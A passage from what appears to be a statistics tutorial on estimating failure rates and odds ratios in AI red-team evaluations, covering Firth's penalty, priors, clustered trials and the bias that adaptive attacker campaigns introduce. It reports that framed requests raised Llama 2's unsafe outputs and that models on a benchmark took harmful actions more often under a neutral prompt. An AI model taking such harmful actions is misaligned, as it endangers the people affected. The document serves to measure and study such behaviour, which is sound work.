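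This happens because Firth's penalty term increases with the information about the coefficients, and a group provides more information when its fitted failure rate is closer to one half. In the red-team example, raising the fitted rate for the 10 trials from the overall 0.1% to 4.5% reduces the log-likelihood by only 0.46, because 10 safe outputs are still quite likely at 4.5%, but increases the penalty term by 1.88. In Bayesian terms, as Beiser-McGrath explains, the Jeffreys prior for the coefficient depends on the intercept. When the intercept is very negative, large positive coefficients have more prior probability than equally large negative ones.

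A separate prior centred at zero doesn't have this link. Both the prior and the likelihood fall as the coefficient rises above zero, so the estimate can't be positive. Log-F(1,1) gives an odds ratio of 0.96 and the Cauchy prior gives 0.97. Median bias reduction has a milder form of Firth's problem and gives an odds ratio of about 16.

The log-F estimate near 1 doesn't show that the feature is harmless. Its 95% profile interval runs from 0.005 to 59, because 10 trials contain almost no information about a failure rate near 0.1%. Beiser-McGrath makes the same point about sanctions, where the posterior distribution looked much like the Cauchy prior. The safeguard also depends on the coding, because priors centred at zero can again produce the wrong sign if the analyst drops the intercept and gives each level of the feature its own coefficient.

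Firth's fitted rate of 4.5% after 10 safe outputs is a sensible guess for a group about which nothing else is known, but the odds ratio compares that guess with a rate estimated from 100,000 trials. If the feature had no effect, 99% of experiments like this one would still find no unsafe outputs in the 10 trials, and nearly all of those would give an odds ratio of around 47. So the estimate is also severely biased in this setting.

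For a feature with no unsafe outputs, Firth's estimate has the wrong sign if the feature has fewer than about $1/(2p)$ trials, where $p$ is the failure rate in the rest of the data. At a rate of 0.1%, that means fewer than about 500 trials. Equivalently, we would expect less than half an unsafe output from the feature's trials if the feature made no difference. The formula is for a single feature, but it is a useful warning in larger models too. The Llama 2 comparison is far above this threshold, because at the framed rate of 30% the 50 plain requests would produce 15 unsafe outputs.

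### The dispute over the Jeffreys prior

The prior depends on the design, and the wrong sign is one consequence. Gelman (2014) notes that the Jeffreys prior changes whenever the analyst adds a predictor, which makes it hard to regard as a general default. *Performance of Firth-and logF-type penalized methods in risk prediction* (Rahman and Sultana, 2017) lists similar objections from Greenland and Mansournia. The prior for one coefficient depends on the correlations between features, and it is hard to tell which odds ratios the prior makes probable. It can also move an estimate outside the range between the maximum likelihood estimate and the prior median. For example, when two groups of very different sizes both have a rate of 10%, the estimated odds ratio can be 1.41 instead of 1.

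In *Dealing with Separation in Logistic Regression Models*, Rainey (2017) argues that the Jeffreys prior, although automatic, often supplies too much prior information. The upper limit of 5,700 for the Llama 2 odds ratio supports this, since it comes entirely from the penalty. But every other prior in the table also determines its own upper limit, so this is a reason to choose the prior deliberately and doesn't favour any particular replacement.

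The strongest argument for the Jeffreys prior is invariance to how features are coded. Firth's odds ratio for the framing is 44 whether the analyst codes the feature as 0 and 1 or as −1 and +1. Log-F(1,1) gives 42 with the first coding but 102 with the second, because the coefficient is then half the log odds ratio and the same prior shrinks it less. Ridge has the same weakness. With $\lambda = 2$, the odds ratio is 4.7 if the feature is coded 0 and 1, and about 14 if the analyst first scales it to a standard deviation of one. When each coefficient has its own prior, the choice of baseline language or model also affects the estimates.

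Firth's method also needs no tuning, so the analyst has less freedom to pick a convenient answer, and its effect on bias is known when the data contain enough failures. In experiments reported by Kosmidis and Firth, where the number of coefficients grew in proportion to the number of observations, Firth's method did much better than maximum likelihood and about as well as a method that Sur and Candès had designed for that setting.

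Greenland and Mansournia prefer a flat prior on the intercept because the average fitted rate then equals the observed rate, which is not true of Firth's method. But if a dataset contains no unsafe outputs, the intercept estimate goes to minus infinity. Gelman is reluctant to omit the prior for this reason, since splitting a dataset may well produce a part with only one outcome. Firth's method still gives finite estimates in that case, though the coefficients may reflect only the group sizes.

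### Choosing a method

Firth's method is a good default if every feature passes the half-an-output check and there is no defensible prior knowledge about the effects. It is especially convenient for features with many categories, because the choice of baseline doesn't matter. An evaluator who mainly wants a test and a lower limit can use it with little disadvantage even when a cell is empty.

Log-F(1,1) is better for large datasets with some rarely used features, where Firth's method can produce false alarms. The evaluator should fix the coding of the features in advance, preferably as 0 and 1 with an ordinary baseline. The two methods otherwise performed similarly in Rahman and Sultana's simulations. With 120 observations and an event rate of 5.5%, Firth's method underestimated the coefficient of a binary feature by 3% on average and log-F(1,1) by 4%, with mean squared errors of 0.76 and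 0.75 respectively.

A stronger prior makes sense if earlier red-teaming suggests that effects are moderate. In the same simulations, log-F(2,2) was biased by 21% but reduced the mean squared error to 0.50. Tuned ridge reduced it to 0.36 with a bias of 35%, but those figures exclude the 51% of datasets where the fit failed to converge. On separated data, a normal prior with a fixed variance is safer than a tuned one. Neither is suitable for a feature that might multiply the odds of harm by several hundred.

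The Cauchy prior allows for large effects while still pulling small ones towards zero. Gelman himself came to think that the prior was too weak in general with a scale of 2.5. At that scale, it gives about a 30% probability to odds ratios above 148 or below 1/148. Such ratios would be surprising for most medical treatments, but less so for attacks on a model that almost never fails otherwise. If the goal is to estimate a difference in failure rates, Alene and colleagues warn that such priors can pull that difference towards zero.

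Median bias reduction is worth considering if an evaluator wants to report a few odds ratios that are equally likely to be too high or too low, and the data contain some failures in every important group. If a cell is empty, the exact median-unbiased estimate is preferable, provided the model is small enough to compute it. Exact regression is also the most defensible way to get a valid interval in small experiments with a few categorical features, though its intervals tend to be wider than necessary.

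One-sided inference is the best choice if the true odds ratio might be infinite, for example because a filter may block every plain request. Every finite estimate would then be wrong, but it would still be true that the odds ratio is at least 6 or 7.

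## What if many trials share a request, a template or a model?

The intervals so far assume that trials are independent, but red-team trials rarely are. Evaluators sample several responses to one request, send paraphrases of it, wrap many requests in one template and give the same prompts to many models. Trials that share a request, template or model tend to have similar outcomes, even if the evaluators fixed every prompt in advance instead of adapting prompts to earlier responses.

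### What repeated trials are worth

A group of trials that share something is called a cluster. The within-cluster correlation, $\rho$, is the correlation between the outcomes of two trials from the same cluster. If requests have different failure probabilities $p_i$ with average $p$, then

$$\rho = \frac{\text{Var}(p_i)}{p(1-p)}.$$

The intraclass correlation, $\rho$, is 0 if all requests are equally likely to fail, and 1 if each request either always fails or never does. With $m$ trials per request, clustering multiplies the variance of the overall failure rate by the design effect, $1+(m-1)\rho$. The effective sample size is the number of trials divided by the design effect.

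Suppose a fifth of all requests produce an unsafe output half the time and the rest never do. The average rate is 10%, the variance of the $p_i$ is 0.04, and $\rho$ is 0.04/0.09, or 0.44. An evaluator draws 50 requests at random from this population.

| Responses per request | Trials | Design effect | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 1 | 50 |
| 10 | 500 | 5 | 100 |
| 100 | 5,000 | 45 | 111 |

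Going from 10 to 100 responses per request adds 4,500 trials but raises the effective sample size by only about 11. The effective sample size can't exceed $50/\rho$, or 112.5, however many responses the evaluator samples.

This calculation is for the failure rate on requests in general. If the evaluator only wants the failure rate on these 50 requests, the responses can be treated as independent given the request, and sampling more responses per request keeps reducing the standard error. With 10 responses per request, the standard error is typically about 1.0 percentage point for the 50 requests and 3.0 points for the population they came from. The usual formula for 500 independent trials gives 1.3 points, which is wrong for both.

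Requests can also be near-duplicates. Llewellyn, Thornton and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks*, measured how tightly prompts cluster by meaning in 15 benchmarks or parts of benchmarks, including the attack collections Garak and HarmBench. Their statistic is about 0.5 for randomly scattered prompts and approaches 1 for strong clustering. It was above 0.6 in all 15 and reached 0.88 for one set of Garak attacks. When they grouped similar prompts in four Garak sets, they found that treating every prompt as independent overstated the number of independent prompts by a factor of 1.3 to 5.6.

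Grouping can change the estimated rate as well as its uncertainty, because a large family of near-duplicates no longer dominates the average. For one model and attack set, the estimated success rate fell from 31% to 26%. Surprisingly, the interval also narrowed, from 22–40% to 24–28%, because the new interval describes the average over the clusters already in the benchmark, with 25 samples of each prompt. It leaves out the uncertainty about which clusters another benchmark would contain.

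Templates can have the same effect. The GSM-Symbolic study generated 50 variants of each of 100 school maths problems and reported that language models consistently did worse on the variants than on the originals. Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, retested 20 of the models with a regression that gave each template its own baseline difficulty. Only 8 of the 20 showed a statistically significant change. For the p-values, they resampled whole templates instead of individual answers, which is the right way to bootstrap clustered data. They also discarded resamples whose fits raised convergence warnings, which could remove the largest estimates when the data are separated.

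Clustering makes a comparison less precise when the feature varies between requests, as topic does. The comparison then has to be made across requests, and the design effect applies much as above. If every request appears both with and without the feature, differences in difficulty between requests largely cancel out, so clustering need not reduce precision.

### The running example as 50 pairs

The Llama 2 comparison is of the second kind, because Nguyen and colleagues used the same 50 requests in both conditions. They published only the totals, but no plain request produced an unsafe output, so we can work out from the totals how many pairs had each combination of outcomes.

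| | Framed version unsafe | Framed version safe |
|---|---|---|
| Plain version unsafe | 0 | 0 |
| Plain version safe | 15 | 35 |

Conditional logistic regression is the standard method for such pairs. It gives each request its own intercept $a_i$ for its difficulty, and then removes the intercepts by looking only at pairs with exactly one unsafe output. Write $\psi$ for the odds ratio of the framing within a request. In such a pair, the probability that the framed version is the unsafe one is

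$$\frac{e^{a_i}\psi}{e^{a_i}+e^{a_i}\psi} = \frac{\psi}{1+\psi},$$

whatever the difficulty of the request. All 15 differing pairs point the same way, so the likelihood is $\{\psi/(1+\psi)\}^{15}$. This keeps rising as $\psi$ grows, and the conditional estimate is infinite too. Matching the requests has removed the differences in difficulty but not the separation.

Firth's penalty adds half a pair in each direction, so the penalised estimate is 15.5/0.5 = 31, with a penalised profile interval from 4.2 to about 4,000. The exact lower limit for $\psi$ is about 3.6, the value at which all 15 pairs would point in the observed direction only 2.5% of the time. The exact method that ignores the pairing gives 4.6. If the framing had no effect, the probability of all 15 pairs pointing the same way, in either direction, would be about 0.00006.

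The estimate of 31 is lower than the unpaired 44 because of the penalty. Normally, an odds ratio within requests is further from 1 than one that pools easy and hard requests. In the unpaired analysis, the penalty adds half an unsafe output to 50 plain trials, but here it adds half a pair to only 15 differing pairs. The 35 pairs that were safe both times don't affect the estimate, and adding a thousand more like them would leave it at 31.

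Running ordinary Firth regression on all 100 trials, with an indicator column for each request, shrinks the estimate severely and gives an odds ratio of only about 12. The model has 51 coefficients, so the penalty adds pseudo-trials with a total weight of 51 to the 100 real trials. Conditioning on the pairs before penalising avoids such severe shrinkage.

The risk difference is 30 percentage points, with a usual standard error of 6.5 points, whether or not the analysis accounts for pairing. The plain outcomes are all the same, so they can't correlate with the framed ones, and these data can't show how much an unsafe plain response would predict an unsafe framed one.

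### Three models that never did harm

Lumen-bench has several kinds of clusters. Bonás and colleagues wrote 108 scenarios and presented each in five languages, with six kinds of social pressure (including none) and two system prompts. That makes 60 versions of each scenario and 6,480 trials per model. Their regression has a fixed effect for each model, which is a separate intercept that accounts for how prone the model is to harmful action. They dropped three of the 30 models because these took no harmful action. Dropping them doesn't change the other maximum likelihood coefficients, so the odds ratio for replacing the ethical system prompt with the neutral one is 11.5 with or without them.

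Average effects in percentage points do change, and we can calculate by how much from the published rates because every model faced the same cases.

| | Ethical prompt | Neutral prompt | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 30 models | 2.76% | 13.64% | 10.9 points |
| The 27 models in the regression | 3.07% | 15.16% | 12.1 points |

Both rows are correct, but the second describes only models that sometimes do harm. An evaluator who reads 12.1 points as the average effect across the full panel overstates that average by a ninth. If half the panel had never done harm, the figure would be double the full-panel average.

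Political scientists have argued about this for years, because most countries in their datasets never have a civil war. Many avoid fixed effects because they think dropping the peaceful countries biases the results. *Fixed effects in rare events data* (Cook, Hays and Franzese, 2018) argues that the problem is the baseline risk, not the coefficients. A fixed-effects coefficient describes change within a unit, and only units with both outcomes carry information about that. But the baseline risk is too high among the units that remain, which usually inflates the estimated effects on probability.

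They propose keeping every unit, giving all units without events one common intercept, and fitting the model with Firth's penalty. They simulated 50 or 100 units observed 20 or 50 times each. With 20 observations per unit, about half the units had no events when the predictor varied little within units. In that case, their method's root mean squared error for the average effect on probability was 9% to 15% of that from ordinary fixed effects. The coefficients were about as accurate as those from conditional regression.

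In Lumen-bench, the common intercept would give the three models a fitted rate of about half a harmful action in 19,440 trials, or 0.003%. The average effect would then be close to the 10.9 points for the full panel. This assumes that every unit would eventually have an event, as Cook and colleagues acknowledge. A model behind a hard block would never have one. The assumption makes little practical difference here, because rates of 0.003% and zero contribute almost the same amount to an average in percentage points.

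Pigini, Pionati and Valentini (2025), in *Grouped fixed effects regularization for binary choice models*, instead sort units into groups with a clustering algorithm and estimate one intercept per group, which makes complete separation less likely. In Lumen-bench, such a method might group the three models with GPT-5-mini, which did harm in 0.05% of its trials. The group's intercept would then be finite without a penalty, but the method would assume that all models in the group are equally prone to harm.

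### Which clusters the standard errors cover

Bonás and colleagues calculated their standard errors by treating each model as one cluster, which gives a 95% interval of 6.5 to 20.1 for the odds ratio of 11.5. The regression has 174,928 trials but only 27 clusters. The interval allows for the possibility that another set of models would respond differently to the system prompt, but not for the effect of using other scenarios. All the models faced the same 108 scenarios, so an unusual one could affect many of them at once. The regression controls for the scenario's ethical category but not for the individual scenario.

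For their claims about language, they compared each model with itself across languages and counted it once. Under the ethical prompt, 14 models did harm more often in Hindi than in English, 4 did so less often, and 12 had the same rate in both, mostly zero. Counting each model once keeps one extreme case from dominating the result. Llama-3.1-8B went from 1.23% in English to 40.22% in Hindi, which alone raised the average over all 30 models by 1.3 percentage points.

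### 0.046% or 2.7%?

Clustering has a much larger effect on conclusions about the three models with no harmful actions. The earlier zero-failure formula gives a 95% upper bound of 0.046% for 6,480 independent trials without a failure. If each of the 108 scenarios counts as one observation, the bound is 2.7%, about 60 times as high.

The 0.046% bound applies only to how often the model would do harm if someone ran the same 6,480 cases again. Because the cases are fixed, it doesn't matter that some are translations of others, provided that the randomness in each response is independent of the randomness in the others. The evaluators requested a temperature of zero for two of the three models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. A rerun would mostly repeat the same responses, so the bound is probably cautious for such a rerun.

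The 2.7% figure is an upper bound on the share of new scenarios in which the model would do harm at least once across the 60 versions. It assumes that the 108 scenarios were a random sample of the scenarios that matter, which they weren't, because the authors divided 11 ethical categories among themselves and wrote the requests. Even so, 2.7% is the better figure for someone deciding whether to deploy the model in an office that will produce its own requests.

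The bound for the average rate per trial on new scenarios lies somewhere between the two, depending on the within-cluster correlation $\rho$. If $\rho$ were 0.1, the design effect would be $1+59\times0.1$, or 6.9, so the 6,480 trials would be equivalent to about 940 independent ones and the bound would be roughly 0.32%. But an evaluator can't estimate $\rho$ from a model that never fails. They could use an estimate from the models that did fail, though a safer model may fail in a different pattern, for instance on a single scenario in every language.

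The zeros seem reliable. The three models made no tool calls at all in these trials, so the language model that judged the tool calls had nothing to misclassify. Gemini 3.1 Pro's zero also wasn't due to an inability to use the tools, because it completed all 110 harmless control tasks.

### Penalised estimating equations

Generalised estimating equations (GEE) are a common way to estimate a feature's average effect across clusters. The analyst guesses how outcomes in the same cluster are related, and the method uses this guess, called the working correlation, to weight the trials. The "sandwich" standard errors are calculated from how much the residuals vary between clusters. With enough clusters, they are valid even if the guess is wrong.

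GEE doesn't prevent separation. If the working correlation is zero, the coefficients are the same as in ordinary logistic regression, so they are infinite for separated data. Geroldinger and colleagues tested three ways to add Firth's penalty, the simplest of which needs only standard software.

1. Run Firth's regression as if the trials were independent, and record the leverages.
2. Add the weighted pseudo-trials to the data, treating each copy of a cluster as a new cluster.
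3. Fit GEE to the enlarged dataset with the chosen working correlation.
4. Calculate the standard errors from the original trials only.

The simulations covered 36 scenarios with 20, 50 or 100 clusters. In the hardest scenario, with 20 small clusters, strong correlation and an event rate of 10%, 65% of the datasets were separated. Ordinary GEE failed to converge in 72% of them, and the version above in 25%. The three penalised versions guarantee a finite estimate only when the working correlation is zero, in which case the coefficients are the same as Firth's. The 95% intervals often covered the true value less than 95% of the time, even with a small-sample correction. The main feature's true odds ratio was only 2, so the simulations provide little evidence about very large effects.

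Sandwich standard errors can be misleadingly small on separated data. Geroldinger and colleagues analysed 533 dental implants in 134 patients, where none of the 24 implants in patients on one type of drug had led to a certain complication. One R package reported a coefficient of −39.03 for the drug with a standard error of only 0.65, which gave a tiny p-value, and it showed no error message. Ordinary logistic regression usually gives a huge standard error here, which at least looks suspicious. A sandwich standard error can be small because it depends on the residuals, which are almost zero in a group that the model predicts perfectly.

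Firth's penalty makes the coefficient estimate finite but doesn't solve this problem. For the Llama 2 data with each request as a cluster, the sandwich standard error of the framing coefficient is 0.34, whereas the usual Firth standard error is 1.47. The sandwich interval for the odds ratio is 23 to 85, nearly the same as the bootstrap interval, and both are misleading because all 50 plain outcomes are identical. The small-sample correction that Geroldinger and colleagues used raises the standard error only to 0.45 and widens the interval to 18–108. When separation makes the maximum likelihood estimate infinite, the exact lower limit of 3.6 from the pairs is much safer.

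These methods can also underestimate the correlation within a cluster, as Touloumis (2026) points out in *Jeffreys-Type Penalized GEE for Correlated Binary Data with an Odds-Ratio Parameterization*. As fitted probabilities approach 0 or 1, the residuals shrink and the estimated working correlation shrinks with them, so the fit treats the trials as nearly independent even when their outcomes are strongly related. His version measures the association between two trials in a cluster by an odds ratio from a pooled table, with ½ added to each cell. For the Llama 2 pairs, this odds ratio is (0.5 × 35.5)/(0.5 × 15.5), or 2.3. It is finite, but the added halves largely determine it because there were no unsafe plain outputs.

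In simulations with four responses per cluster, ordinary GEE failed on every separated dataset, while Touloumis's penalised versions converged in at least 99.87% of runs. The penalised versions always detected the feature responsible for complete separation, and nearly always detected the one responsible for quasi-complete separation. But under quasi-complete separation, the 95% intervals for a second feature, which wasn't responsible for the separation, had coverage as low as 81% with 30 clusters and about 94% with 500. Many red-team studies have fewer than 30 models or templates, though they may have hundreds of requests.

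The analyst also has to choose the strength of the penalty. Touloumis reanalysed a clinic's data in which all four women on the active treatment had good respiratory status at every follow-up visit. He left out one patient at a time and tested how well models fitted with different penalties predicted that patient's outcomes. A weaker penalty gave better predictions for the four women, a stronger one gave better predictions for the other 51 patients, and these differences nearly cancelled out. He kept the default strength of ½.

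### Penalised mixed models

A mixed model gives each cluster its own intercept but treats the intercepts as draws from a normal distribution, whose variance it estimates. Długosz and colleagues used this kind of model for their maths templates. The model's coefficients describe effects within a cluster, like those of conditional regression, whereas GEE estimates the effect on the pooled rates. Clusters with no unsafe outputs stay in the analysis, because the normal distribution keeps their intercepts from going to minus infinity.

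The coefficients of the features can still be infinite, and the estimated variance can also be zero or infinite. Sterzinger and Kosmidis (2022), in *Maximum softly-penalized likelihood for mixed effects logistic regression*, illustrate this with an experiment on whether starfish attacked corals guarded by crabs, shrimp, both or neither. Each of the ten blocks had two corals per treatment. After they removed one atypical observation, as an earlier analysis had done, the maximum likelihood estimates were infinite. Two optimisation routines stopped at different points and reported intercepts of 15.88 and 15.37.

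One remedy is to put a separate prior on each coefficient, but then the answer depends on the baseline, as it did with the separate priors for ordinary regression. Changing the baseline should only change the sign of the comparison between corals with both protectors and corals with none.

| Method | Both, baseline none | None, baseline both |
|---|---|---|
| Normal priors | −4.73 | 5.75 |
| t priors | −6.47 | 6.70 |
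| Sterzinger and Kosmidis | −9.64 | 9.63 |

Sterzinger and Kosmidis penalise the feature coefficients with the Jeffreys prior from the model without random intercepts, and add a separate penalty that keeps the variance away from zero and infinity. They scale both penalties so that their influence fades as the data grow. They prove that all the estimates are finite, which nobody has yet proved for penalised GEE with a nonzero working correlation. Maximum likelihood ran into problems in 9.25% of 10,000 simulated datasets based on the coral experiment. The normal and t priors shrank the coefficients so much that their 95% intervals contained the true values too rarely.

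This method is attractive for red-team data with many requests and several templates because it can include clusters without failures and still estimate effects within a request. But it can't make up for a lack of clusters. The running example has 50 requests but only one fictional template, so no regression can estimate how much the result would change with a different story. To estimate that, the evaluators would have to write more templates and treat each one as a cluster.

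## What fails when the attacker adapts?

The analyses so far, including those for clustered trials, assume that the evaluators fixed the prompts and the number of trials before seeing any responses. Most attackers instead reword a prompt after a refusal, return to ideas that looked promising, and stop when something works. A campaign is a sequence of trials in which earlier responses influence later prompts or the decision to stop. Its trials still fit into the usual table with one row per trial, and Firth's method still returns a finite estimate, but that estimate can be biased, and the method can make the bias worse.

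### Four kinds of adaptation

- Selection: the attacker chooses the next prompt on the basis of earlier outcomes.
- Stopping: the attacker stops after a success, or gives up after some refusals.
- Memory: the model's response depends on earlier turns of the conversation as well as on the current prompt.
- Incomplete logs: the attacker saves the successes and discards everything else.

Selection and stopping leave the likelihood intact. Write $H_{t-1}$ for everything recorded before trial $t$. The probability of the whole dataset is

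$$\prod_t P(x_t \mid H_{t-1})\,P(y_t \mid x_t, H_{t-1}).$$

The first factor describes the attacker's decision to continue and choice of the next prompt. It doesn't involve the coefficients $\beta$ if the attacker decides only from the recorded history. The second factor is the usual $\sigma(x_t^\top\beta)$ for an unsafe output, or one minus that for a safe one, provided the features capture everything in the history that affects the response. The likelihood therefore depends on $\beta$ just as it would if the evaluators had planned every trial in advance.

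For adaptively collected data, the software prints the same coefficients, standard errors and intervals as it would for a planned experiment with the same table. But bias and coverage are averages over all the datasets a procedure could have produced. An adaptive procedure produces different datasets from a planned one, so its bias and coverage can differ too. A Bayesian posterior depends only on the likelihood and the prior, so an analyst who chose a log-F(1,1) prior beforehand can interpret the posterior as usual, although its intervals have no guaranteed coverage.

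A model's response can depend on earlier turns in the conversation as well as the current prompt. Suppose a model refuses a direct request but complies after five harmless turns on the same subject. Unless the data include those turns, the regression attributes the success to the wording of the sixth prompt. A few columns can rarely summarise a long conversation, so the coefficients may have no clear interpretation for multi-turn attacks.

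Logs that omit failures are worse, because no method can recover the odds ratio from successes alone. Suppose an attacker saved 30 successes with role play and 10 without, and no failures. Firth's odds ratio is (30.5/0.5)/(10.5/0.5), or 2.9, which only reflects how many successes of each kind the attacker saved. If the log had kept a random tenth of all failures, with or without role play, the estimated odds of success would be ten times too high in both groups, but their ratio would be about right.

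### Stopping at success reverses the bias

For a single group of trials with a small failure rate $p$, the log-odds is close to $\log p$. If the evaluators fix the number of trials $n$, the maximum likelihood estimate of the log-odds has a first-order bias of about $-1/(2np)$, which Firth's method corrects by adding half an unsafe output to the count.

Now suppose the evaluators continue until the $r$-th unsafe output. The number of unsafe outputs is then fixed, and the number of trials $N$ varies around $r/p$ with a variance of about $r/p^2$. Because $N$ is in the denominator of the estimated rate, expanding the logarithm to second order gives an upward bias:

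$$E\log\frac{r}{N} \approx \log p + \frac{\text{Var}(N)}{2(r/p)^2} \approx \log p + \frac{1}{2r}.$$

When the true rate is very small, adding half an unsafe output raises the estimated log-odds by roughly another $1/(2r)$, so Firth's correction has the wrong sign and about doubles the bias.

| Stop at unsafe output number | Maximum likelihood | Firth | Subtracting half an unsafe output |
|---|---|---|---|
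| 1 | +0.58 | +0.98 | −0.12 |
| 2 | +0.27 | +0.49 | −0.02 |
| 5 | +0.10 | +0.20 | 0.00 |
| 20 | +0.03 | +0.05 | 0.00 |

An error of 0.98 in the log-odds multiplies the odds by about 2.7. The last column uses the estimate $(r-\tfrac12)/N$, which Firth's general method gives with the bias formula for this stopping rule.

The Jeffreys prior also depends on the stopping rule. It is the square root of the Fisher information, which for one group is the expected number of trials times $p(1-p)$. If sampling stops at the $r$-th unsafe output, the expected number of trials is $r/p$, so the information is $r(1-p)$ and the prior no longer pushes $p$ away from zero.

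| Why there were 500 trials | Fisher information | Estimate with the Jeffreys prior | Bias-reduced estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planned in advance | $500p(1-p)$ | 5.5/501 = 1.10% | 5.5/501 = 1.10% |
| The fifth unsafe output came on trial 500 | $5(1-p)$ | 5/500.5 = 1.00% | 4.5/500 = 0.90% |

The Jeffreys prior and bias reduction give the same estimate when the number of trials is planned in advance, but not when a stopping rule determines it, so an analyst would then have to choose between them. Standard Firth software always treats the number of trials as planned.

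The intervals also become less reliable when the evaluators let the results decide when to stop. If the true rate is 1% and they run a fixed 100 trials, the 95% penalised profile interval covers the true rate 98% of the time. If they instead stop at the first unsafe output, which also takes 100 trials on average, coverage is only about 85%. Nearly all the misses happen when the first unsafe output comes so early that the whole interval is above the true rate. Stopping at the fifth unsafe output raises coverage to about 93%.

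These errors partly cancel in comparisons between groups of prompts. If the evaluators stop testing each group after the same number of unsafe outputs and both rates are small, the odds ratio has almost no bias. The errors remain if the evaluators send a fixed number of plain requests but stop sending framed requests after the first unsafe output.

### One campaign or many

The bias depends on the number of successes behind a coefficient, so it matters how an analyst combines campaigns. Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2019), in *Are sample means in multi-armed bandits positively or negatively biased?*, give the exact average of the observed rate when sampling stops at the first success:

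$$E\left[\frac1N\right] = \frac{p\log(1/p)}{1-p}.$$

For a true rate of 1% this is 4.7%, so an evaluator who averages the success rates of individual campaigns will get a figure nearly five times too high. Dividing total successes by total trials avoids most of this bias. With 100 campaigns at the same true rate, $r$ is 100 and the bias is negligible.

Requests differ in how often they produce unsafe outputs. Suppose half of them do so 50% of the time and half 1% of the time, so the average rate is 25.5%. An attacker who stops at the first unsafe output spends two trials on average on an easy request and 100 on a hard one. Pooling the trials then gives about 2 unsafe outputs in 102 trials, or 2%, because nearly all the trials went to hard requests. Giving each request its own coefficient would remove this bias, but each coefficient would then depend on a single unsafe output, and that is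 where Firth's method has its largest error.

Evaluators can also stop because of a test result. If they test at five evenly spaced points and stop as soon as the p-value falls below 0.05, the chance of a false positive is about 14%, even though it is 5% for each test alone.

Stopping after a run of refusals creates the opposite risk. Chang tabulates how the estimated failure rate falls as safe outputs accumulate, with half a safe output and half an unsafe one added to the counts. After nine safe outputs in a row, the estimate is 5%. If the evaluators take that as enough evidence of safety, a model with a true failure rate of 10% has a 39% chance of passing on its first nine trials.

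### Sampling until the separation disappears

Sampling until separated data overlap is a natural reaction, and it is also a stopping rule. When Šinkovec and colleagues tried this in simulations, one dataset needed 6,424 extra observations. They fitted the enlarged datasets by maximum likelihood and by Firth's method, and compared both sets of results with those from Firth's method on the original data.

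The stopping rule biases estimates towards zero. Maximum likelihood did reasonably well on the enlarged datasets because this offset its usual small-sample bias away from zero. Firth's method already removes that small-sample bias, so in most scenarios the extra sampling made its estimates more biased towards zero. In a few scenarios, Firth's method had both lower bias and lower mean squared error on the smaller original dataset. In two scenarios with an original sample of 80 and the strongest effect, coverage of the 95% profile interval fell below 89%.

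In the study of bowel purgatives, Firth's method gave the purgative that had always worked a coefficient of 1.95 in the original data but −0.84 in the added observations alone. The bias arises because sampling continued until the added patients included a failure.

The extra observations were still informative, raising the average power of Firth's method from 26% to 38% among scenarios with a 10% outcome rate and a real effect. The problem is the stopping rule. Evaluators who can run more trials should fix the size of a second batch in advance and accept whatever result it gives. If they want an estimate that the first batch's result didn't influence, they should analyse the second batch separately.

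In the running example, the rule would mean sending plain requests to Llama 2 until one produced an unsafe output. If the true rate of unsafe outputs for plain requests is 0.1%, the estimated log-odds would on average be 0.58 too high with maximum likelihood and 0.98 too high with Firth's method. The odds ratio for the framing would therefore typically be too low, by a factor of about 1.8 with maximum likelihood and 2.7 with Firth's method.

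### Dropping features that fail early

Attackers also abandon ideas. Suppose every feature on a list has a true success rate of 20%. The attacker tries each one once, drops it if the model refuses, and otherwise tries it nine more times.

| First trial | Probability | Final record | Average observed rate | Firth's fitted rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe output | 80% | 0 of 1 | 0% | 25% |
| Unsafe output | 20% | 1 of 10 or more | 28% | 30% on average |

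The mean observed rate is 0.2 × 28%, or 5.6%, little more than a quarter of the true rate. Firth's method adds half a safe output and half an unsafe one to each feature's counts, so each abandoned feature gets 0.5/2, or 25%, and the average over all features is 26%. This average is close to the true rate only by coincidence, because every feature that fails its only trial gets 25%, whether its true rate is 20% or one in a million. Against a well-measured baseline of 1%, such a feature would have an odds ratio of 33, which is another case of the wrong-direction result for rarely used features.

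Shin and colleagues prove a formula that explains the 5.6%. For a feature with $N$ trials and observed rate $\hat p$,

$$E[\hat p] - p = -\frac{\text{Cov}(\hat p, N)}{E[N]}.$$

A feature gets 2.8 trials on average, and the covariance is 0.403 because features with higher observed rates get more trials. The bias is therefore −0.144, so a true rate of 20% is estimated as 5.6% on average. The pooled rate is unbiased here, since the expected number of unsafe outputs per feature is 0.56 and 0.56/2.8 is 20%. But the pooled rate only describes the features as a group, and the regression is supposed to distinguish between them.

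The same downward bias occurs under many selection rules. In *Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias*, Nie, Tian and colleagues (2017) prove that each feature's observed rate is, on average, at or below its true rate if the rule meets two conditions: a better record never makes a feature less likely to be chosen, and the record of a feature that isn't chosen doesn't affect which other feature is chosen. The bias arises because a feature with a lucky start gets more trials, which bring its rate back down, while a feature with an unlucky start gets fewer, so its rate tends to stay low.

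Their smallest example has two features and three trials. The attacker tries each feature once and gives the third trial to the one that did better, or to the first feature if they tie. If both features have a true rate of 20%, the average observed rate is 18.4% for the first and 13.6% for the second. This difference comes entirely from the rule for ties.

Collecting more data may not remove the bias caused by adaptive sampling. In simulations with two options and continuous outcomes, Nie and colleagues always chose the option with the best average so far. The average bias was −0.29 after eight rounds and still −0.2 after 1,000, because an option that started badly might never be chosen again. Rules that allow for uncertainty by returning to neglected options had less of this problem.

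Reporting the most successful feature has the opposite effect and biases its estimated rate upward. If ten features all have a true rate of 10% and each gets 50 trials, the highest of the ten observed rates averages about 17%. In a typical campaign, the attacker selects features, decides when to stop and then reports the most successful one. Shin and colleagues warn that the net bias can then be positive or negative, so an evaluator can't assume that adaptive red-teaming gives a conservative estimate.

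### What happens to a logistic regression

Zhang, Janson and Murphy (2021), in *Statistical Inference with M-Estimators on Adaptively Collected Data*, tested ordinary logistic regression on data from a bandit algorithm, which gradually favours the options that have worked. They simulated two equally good options and fitted the correct model. The 90% confidence regions contained the true coefficients less than 90% of the time, and coverage didn't improve with more trials.

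The problem is worst when neither option is better. Early luck then decides which one the algorithm favours, so the number of trials each option gets varies widely between repetitions of the experiment. The precision of the estimates therefore varies too, and the usual normal approximation fails even in large samples. This matters for red-teaming because a significance test should control false positives when a feature has no effect.

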